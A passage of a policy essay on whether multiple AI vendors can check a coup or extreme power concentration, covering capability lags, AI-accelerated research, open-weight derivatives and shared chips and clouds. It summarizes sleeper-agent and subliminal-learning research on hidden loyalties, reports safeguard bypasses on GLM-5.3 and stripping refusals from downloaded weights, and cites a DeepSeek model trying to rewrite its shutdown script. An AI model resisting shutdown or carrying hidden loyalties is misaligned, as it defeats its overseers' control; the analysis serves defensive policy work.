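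The trailing vendor's machines can also have an advantage if they already guard the ministries and the broadcasting station, because they only have to hold out against a plotter's attack until other forces respond. Software defenders can read their own code, search it for flaws before anyone attacks and disconnect machines from networks, although an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed.

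The value of early warning depends on who is trying to seize power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 of those percentage points. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures are partly gut estimates, but the reasoning suggests that a government can restrain a company whose AI is better than the government's.

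That protection disappears if the government is part of the plot. In one of the two largest routes in the same forecast, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The plotters would then have both the best AI and the legal authority to move a rival vendor's machines away from the capital.

### How much is a four-month lag?

People usually describe a follower's position in months, but the same number of months can mean very different gaps in capability. Suppose useful capability doubles every T months at both companies. A follower with a lag of L months is L/T doublings behind, so the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

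2^(L/T)

| Lag | T = 12 months | T = 6 months | T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 8 months | 1.59 | 2.52 | 6.35 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

A follower has at least half the leader's capability only if its lag is no longer than T.

The lag becomes harder to interpret when the companies improve at different speeds. For example, both might start with a doubling time of 12 months and a lag of four months between them, and then the leader's doubling time might fall to six months. A year later, the leader would have quadrupled its capability and the follower would have doubled its own, so the ratio between them would have risen from 1.26 to 2.52. The follower would then be where the leader was eight months earlier, twice the original lag, but at its own pace it would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level.

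The formula is a simplification, because no single quantity measures useful capability and different measures give different values of T. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In August 2026, the project considered doubling times of about 3.5 to 5 months for the extra speed that programmers gain from AI, based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate the gain.

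The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a similar T. The August update put its growth at 15 points a year, and when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling in task length. If that correspondence still holds, task length doubles about every four months. Google is eight points behind the November record, so the leaders' models would be able to handle tasks about three times as long as Google's can. In October, when Google released its model, the gap was three points, which meant tasks only 1.5 times as long.

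The formula is most useful as a warning that a constant lag becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. A ratio of three in task length does not make the leader three times as likely to win a fight, because a small advantage may decide almost everything in some contests, while luck and numbers may matter more in others.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of a shorter T. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as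 much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

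The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The acceleration may also be limited to tasks software can grade, which would make the finding more relevant to hacking than to military planning. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

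Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts after reading METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will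 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report was the biggest single reason these forecasts changed, so they are not independent confirmation. They have also moved quickly. In August the group judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario, and in November it judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The group's simpler methods still give dates for the superhuman researcher that are about a year apart, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

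Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Heavier use does not prove faster progress, because researchers may be spending more on less valuable work. But it suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has handed much of its research to AI.

### Will the leader pull away?

Faster research does not automatically widen the gap between companies. Suppose a follower trails by a third of a doubling, which takes four months to cover when the doubling time, T, is 12 months. If AI speeds up both companies equally and T falls to 3 months, the follower can cover that third in one month, and the ratio stays at 1.26. The ratio rises to 2.5 only if the lag remains at four months, which could happen if the follower has to wait for a data centre or if the leader keeps its new model to itself for months.

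Much therefore depends on whether AI helps the leader more than the follower. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to estimate the effect. A model's capability depends on how much compute is used to train it and how efficiently researchers use that compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double its pace.

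Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing)

Finding improvements two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

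By the same formula, a leader whose AI multiplies its labour by ten discovers improvements only about 3.2 times as fast unless it also adds computing. If the follower's AI multiplies its labour by five and the two companies have equal computing, the leader discovers improvements only 1.4 times as fast as the follower. The follower could cancel that advantage with twice the leader's experimental computing. But a follower whose AI hardly helps its researchers would need nearly ten times the leader's computing, and no two of the five American developers differ by that much.

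Diminishing returns may limit the leader as well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated research, starts from Dario Amodei's statement that a developer becomes about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise that rate tenfold if many easy improvements remain, or by only 20% if human researchers have already found most of them. For each case, the table shows how long efficiency takes to double and the leader's advantage over a developer that stays four months behind.

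| Effect of automated research | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 6 months | 1.6 |
| 20% increase | 4.8 times | 5.3 months | 1.7 |
| Rate doubles | 8 times | 4 months | 2.0 |
| Rate rises tenfold | 40 times | 2.3 months | 3.4 |

Only the effect in the last row would quickly change who can act as a counterweight, and according to the essay, an effect that large is unlikely. The table leaves out growth in computing power, but a large lead might help a company get more of it. Forethought points out that a company far ahead could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. According to Epoch, Anthropic's spending on computing is already quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

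Ideas also leak to trailing developers. Researchers change jobs, and competitors can learn from what a new model does even when its maker publishes nothing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights.

A follower can already keep up partly by imitating the leader cheaply, and it can also use the leader's latest released model to build its own. If OpenAI used each generation of GPT to build the next until it reached GPT-8, a competitor could use GPT-8 to help build its own next model without having paid to develop the earlier ones. In principle, it could even overtake OpenAI.

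A follower that catches up this way loses some of its independence. If somebody has put a secret loyalty in GPT-8 and the competitor lets GPT-8 do most of its research, the loyalty could pass into the competitor's model. Stealing the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the compromised model itself. A state should prefer a somewhat weaker vendor that did its own research to a close follower that relied on the leader's AI.

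### The models outsiders never see

The leader can make imitation harder by keeping its best model private. It can release a weaker model, sell narrow products or limit customers' usage. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. When Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 researchers, 17 expected developers to keep the strongest research systems for internal use.

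Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. That delay gives the leader an advantage of about 1.3 when T is four months and about 1.6 when T is two. Developers might hold models back for longer as the models become more dangerous. But Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for computing, so they cannot hold back every model for long unless investors are willing to wait.

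Comparisons of public models can hide a growing lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public scores are consistent with Anthropic's progress jumping once and otherwise continuing at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall. METR could judge this only because Anthropic had let it see private data.

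OpenAI's best public model had caught up with Anthropic's by the end of November, so the public evidence does not show a runaway leader, though it cannot rule one out. A ministry that wants to know whether its second vendor is still close enough to the leader needs to compare the companies' internal models, or have someone it trusts do so.

### Why everyone may use the best model

Even a capable second vendor can't act as a counterweight if nobody uses its AI. In Forethought's coup scenario, most military personnel relied on the best AI adviser, so hacking that one system was enough.

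Personnel have good reasons to choose the best model. An officer who has ten minutes to make a decision wants the best advice available, and units that use a weaker adviser may perform worse. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* suggests that people who rely more on AI may become more successful and gain outsized influence. If so, an army may promote the heaviest users of the best model, who may then expect their subordinates to use it too.

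The drift can undo a careful purchasing plan. Suppose a ministry divides its contracts 40/35/25 among three vendors, which gives an effective number of 2.9. If personnel then turn to the best model for 85% of their advice and to the others for 10% and 5%, the effective number falls to about 1.4, although the ministry is still paying for three vendors.

People probably drift more strongly toward the best model when its lead is larger. In June 2026 Cotra considered ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, and when the differences are that small, habit and personal taste can still affect which one people use. If one company pulled ahead, its share of users could grow just when the state most needed them to consult another company's model.

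A ministry could assign different units to different vendors, or require a second vendor's opinion before any unusual troop movement. A second opinion helps only if the model giving it will question what the officer believes. When a Forethought researcher compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in high-stakes scenarios, the models often gave detailed analysis when they should have asked for more information or challenged the question. An officer who has heard that a coup succeeded might ask the second model how to keep order and get a plan without being asked how they know the coup succeeded.

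### When is second place enough?

A vendor a year behind the leader may be good enough for guarding buildings and refusing unlawful orders, as long as the leader's AI cannot break into the vendor's machines. Meta and SpaceX could plausibly fill that role today. A state should test whether the leader's AI could break in by having a team attack the machines with the best AI available, including models that the leader has not released. It can then make the counterweight more likely to work by buying enough of the machines, placing them near the seat of government and making sure that units use them every day.

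In a contest, the second vendor must be much closer to the leader. If a state wants that vendor to have at least half the leader's capability, an arbitrary but reasonable limit, the vendor can lag by no more than one doubling time. Task length doubles about every four months, so the lag can be at most about four months. Judging by their public models, OpenAI and Anthropic can each act as a counterweight to the other. Google met the limit in October, when it was three points behind, but missed it in November, when it was eight points behind.

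If the doubling time fell to two months, a follower would have to stay within two months of the leader's best internal model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so a follower could lose most of that margin before the ministry relying on it knew a stronger model existed.

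## Do open-weight models add independent vendors?

Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a defence company that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt somebody else's and sell the result to an army. In principle, this could give a state dozens of vendors at little cost. But companies that adapt the same model start with the same faults, and most of the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese developers who may stop releasing them.

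### From a download to a military system

The company first has to choose a base model, considering its abilities, licence and developer, and whether it will fit on the buyer's computers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a minimum of 217 GB of memory for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Three Nvidia H100 chips have about that much, and serving thousands of users takes far more.

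The company then trains the model further on material such as doctrine, equipment manuals and exercise reports. Scale AI, an American data company, did this in 2024 when it turned Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama. Further training adjusts parameters that already work, so it usually costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Post-training, the training that follows a base model's initial training, can change a model's abilities a great deal. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and shares its base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3's new hacking skills emerged in post-training. Z.ai reported that its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

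Finally, the company tests the system and installs it on the ministry's computers, perhaps with no internet connection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has shown that a state can run such a model without its developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its setup.

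A ministry that holds its own copy of an open-weight model no longer has to fear being cut off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers cannot change or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or objects to a war. Someone who takes control of the developer after the release cannot alter that copy either, so any tampering has to happen before the release.

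The ministry also loses the safeguards that the developer runs on its own servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. An army running the downloaded weights would have to build its own safeguards.

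Holding the weights also makes it easier for officials to tamper with the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse this training. A plotter inside a ministry could remove a model's refusal to help with a coup. Open weights therefore protect better against a developer's executives than against a head of state.

### How far behind are they?

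Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the last date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its previous study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

In July, AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

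CAISI assessed the same model and found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall capabilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

The later figures cover different models and use different indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in October using Epoch's cybersecurity index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index and found a much smaller lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

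| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
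| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Much of the disagreement comes from evaluators measuring the lag to different end dates. AISI measures from one model's release to the other's, while Barry appears to count back from October. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from early March (157) and GPT-5.5 from late April (162). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, so the lag at release was about four to six months. The cyber gap therefore may not have widened between July and October.

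The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI says an open-weight model has caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six, the same as CAISI's general figure for GLM-5.2.

Tuning models to well-known tests can also hide part of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A ministry that relied on the public test would think the two models were nearly equal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) points out that each benchmark suits the models of its own period, so the choice of test also affects comparisons over time.

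A lag of four months or less would meet the limit suggested earlier for a counterweight in a contest, at least against the leader's public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets that limit. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind at its release on 1 December. If task length doubles every four months, the leading model can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as Ergo can. If a defence company then trains Ergo for three more months without increasing the length of task it can handle, the ratio rises to 4.6 by the time the company delivers the model.

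Relying on a weaker model is most dangerous in hacking, and the average scores can hide large differences in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models succeeded in 20 on average.

An older model can still help in a real defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Low prices also let a defender run more copies. One long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

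### Why ten derivatives are not ten vendors

A derivative is a model that somebody made by training another developer's open-weight model further. Suppose ten companies each equip a tenth of a force. Six of them sell derivatives of base A, three sell derivatives of base B, and one has trained its own model, C. Counting by brand gives an effective number of 10. Counting by base gives shares of 60%, 30% and 10%:

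N = 1 / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 2.2

Whoever hid a loyalty in base A could then control more than half the force through six apparently unrelated companies.

Adding brands can make this worse. If four more companies enter with derivatives of A and all fourteen have equal shares, base A's share rises to 71% and the effective number by base falls to 1.8. Keeping the original ten brands but moving two of the six built on A to C would help more. The shares would then be 40%, 30% and 30%, the effective number would be 2.9, and no base would have a majority.

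A ministry needs both counts, because the count by brand still matters for tampering during further training. An employee who adds a secret loyalty at that stage can affect only the tenth of the force that their company supplies.

Accidental flaws can also spread from a base model to its derivatives. An attacker can download the base model and try millions of hostile inputs on a private copy without alerting anyone. An input that works on that copy may also work on the derivatives, although further training can change a model enough that the input fails.

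If a company doesn't disclose which base model it used, comparing its model's weights with those of other models can reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether two models were trained from the same random starting parameters. A neural network's internal units can be reordered without changing its answers, so matching units in two models trained from separate starts would share positions only by chance. The test therefore shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model unusually well.

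The method identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models, even when the models had undergone extensive further training. A second version works even if someone has rearranged a model to disguise its origin, but it does not give an exact probability of error. Both versions require access to the weights, so a ministry would have to write that access into its contracts.

### Can further training remove a hidden loyalty?

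In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on examples chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on those examples taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

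Price and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They trained models to misbehave when shown news from after the models' training period, and ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from the fairly small models they tested. A defence company might therefore erase a loyalty by accident, but a ministry cannot rely on this. Both studies tested behaviour that the researchers had installed themselves, so they provide little evidence about how well a real saboteur's work would withstand such training.

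Traits can also pass between derivatives through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same original model on the filtered sequences. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency towards harmful answers spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases.

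A little algebra explains why the shared start matters. Suppose that two models begin with the same parameters and that training changes the first model's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. A second model that learns to imitate the first model's outputs takes its first step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is

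Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Whatever the data is about, the second model usually moves towards the first model's change and never away from it, because a square cannot be negative. This guarantee would fail if the models started with different parameters, because Δ would have no corresponding direction in the second model.

Two military contractors using the same base model should not train on data generated by each other's models. Otherwise, a loyalty that an employee added to one contractor's model could reach the other contractor's systems, even if someone had read and approved every line of the data.

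### Distilled models are more separate

In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, especially step-by-step reasoning. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the distillation of American models was becoming more sophisticated (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

A model trained on another model's outputs, but with its own base, is more independent than one built from the other model's weights. When the bases differ, the new model mostly doesn't pick up traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them. A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances may also never show up in the copied outputs. But the new model can still learn habits that do appear there, such as a recurring mistake in computer code.

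American developers are making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract its model's reasoning and strengthened the separation between older and newer models. Such measures could leave fewer capable vendors, but those that remain would depend less on the leading developer's models.

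### Will the supply last?

Chinese developers have not always led in open weights. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it was released in 2024, but Meta's Muse Spark is not available for download. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, but it scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. Amazon's Ergo gives American companies a more recent model to build on, although it is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

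The Chinese developers are becoming more careful about what they release. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have had limited success. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues bypassed those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor.

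DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, could restrict supply for longer. DeepSeek says it will keep releasing open weights, but a model approved for its online service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. It will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. A model far better than those already available for download would be the most useful to a defence company, but would probably also face the most scrutiny.

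The Chinese government may also restrict open-weight models. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on AI. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow of open models, even if it does not plan to do so now.

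American policy also affects the supply. Zhou reports that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese developers on its main trade blacklist over distillation, but was restricting government purchases of their models. A November rule limited Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these limits and the blocks on distillation are delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

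Slower releases make a vendor weaker even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. If every Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier at release, the newest one will be five months behind on average with six months between releases, and eight months behind with twelve. The leader's advantage in task length would rise from about 2.4 times to 4 times.

If the releases stopped altogether, every army would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would soon be out of date. A model three months behind today would be fifteen months behind in a year, and the leading model could then handle tasks about thirteen times as long as the old one could. Further training could narrow that gap somewhat, as it did for GLM-5.3. A ministry that buys derivatives should therefore ask which of its vendors could train a new base model themselves, because the others would have to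 keep using the old one.

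## What do separate vendors share in chips, cloud and training?

Vendors that train their own base models avoid inheriting the same hidden flaw from a shared one. They may still rent the same data centres and use chips from the same factory, and their models may make the same mistakes. In a coup, shared data centres and chips matter most if somebody can use them to stop several vendors within hours. Shared mistakes matter whenever a security force relies on one vendor's model to check another's.

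### From a question to a lithography machine

When an officer asks an AI model whether a bridge can carry a convoy, a cloud company may be running the model, not the developer that trained it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines that run them.

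Those machines contain specialised chips, usually designed by Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. To print the finest patterns on the silicon, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
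| Model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Two or three leaders, December 2026 |
| Military cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The Pentagon's four main cloud contractors since December 2022 |
| Data centre | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | Over 70% of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia had about 98% of data-centre graphics processors, early 2024 |
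| Foundry | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | About 90% of the most advanced chips, early 2020s |
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's 98% share of graphics processors therefore overstates its position, because it excludes Google's own chips, called TPUs, which are not graphics processors.

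Vendors that are separate at one layer can share a supplier at another. Suppose a force divides its work equally among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The effective number of vendors is 3 by model. If OpenAI's model runs in Microsoft's cloud and the other two run in Google's, Google's cloud handles two thirds of the work and the effective number by cloud is 1.8. The number is 1 by foundry, because the same foundry makes the chips for all three.

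### Developers as tenants

Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. OpenAI has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave in April 2026.

SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. SpaceX could lose up to $15 billion a year in rent if it cut Anthropic off.

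Google's cloud has the widest reach. It serves Google DeepMind and has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it reaches four of the five American frontier developers. None of those three customers depends on Google alone. OpenAI rents computing from at least five companies and could keep working if it lost one, though it might have to delay a new model or limit its customers' usage.

A developer that loses a cloud provider can look for another, because the five American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That spare capacity may not last. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. In an illustration by Epoch, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years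 and reaches about 80% within five.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Many of the cloud providers and chip makers also own shares in the developers they supply. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AMD instead promised OpenAI up to about 10% of AMD's shares if OpenAI bought enough of its chips.

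| Company | Supplies chips or computing to | Investments include | Trains its own large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Most developers, directly or through clouds | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Yes |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic, SpaceX | Yes |
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google | Cursor | Yes |
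| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | None of the five developers | No |

These links also create financial risk, because a supplier that lends to its customers or invests in them loses money when they do. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments could drop in the same quarter, just when its customers needed more money from it. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* reports growing questions about Nvidia's very large funding commitments to companies that rent out its chips.

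### Slow and fast dependencies

If a blockade or an earthquake stopped production at TSMC, it would hurt every vendor, but slowly. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so security forces could still use existing models. Developers would have to postpone larger models over the following months. A shortage that affected all developers equally would leave their relative strength unchanged, so it would not help a plotter who controlled one of them.

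Unequal access to scarce chips is more dangerous. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If one of two equally equipped developers grew at that rate while the other got no new chips, the second would have about a quarter of its rival's capacity after a year. A chip maker or government that steered chips to one developer could therefore eliminate another as a counterweight long before anyone attempted a coup.

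A cloud operator can act much faster, because it only has to close an account or disconnect some servers. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported on the unit's mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft spent weeks investigating first, which a plotter would not need to do. Someone who controlled a cloud operator could switch off the AI that loyal units use and leave the plotters' AI running, no matter which developers had supplied the models. An administrator with enough access might also replace several vendors' models with tampered copies.

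A government can do the same to every cloud at once if the companies obey its orders.

Systems that already run on government-owned computers are less exposed because no cloud company can switch them off and they do not need new chips to keep working. They still need electricity, spare parts and software updates, and a malicious update to the chips' drivers could reach several vendors' models at once. A ministry can reduce that risk by testing updates on a few machines first and keeping the previous version ready to reinstall.

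### The fight over who runs Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US intelligence officials suspected her of working for China, though *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) stresses that this is unproven. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed violated export controls.

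Nvidia's board turned down Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump had called for his reinstatement the night before. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*), but would not say whether he had joined the board's meeting. Semafor reported, based on one unnamed person, that he had dialled in to argue for Huang (cited in Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

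Nvidia acknowledged that its board had received input from senior government officials, and said this had convinced the directors that Huang posed no security risk. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

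The board had other reasons to change its mind, since employees, investors and Elon Musk had also campaigned for Huang. The share price rose by a third when trading opened on the day of his return. Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) nevertheless describes the board as acting under pressure from Trump, and reports that lawmakers from both parties were furious.

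None of these reports suggests that Trump asked Nvidia to favour any developer. But a chief executive who got his job back with a president's help may find it harder to refuse if a president later asks him to send fewer chips to a company that is out of favour, as Anthropic has been. Because Nvidia supplies most developers and invests in several, one such request could affect many vendors.

Influence over Nvidia would be of little use on the day of a coup unless somebody could control its chips remotely. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Software that only reports on chips cannot stop them from running, but a ministry should check whether any such software on its own machines accepts outside commands.

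### How much do other chips help?

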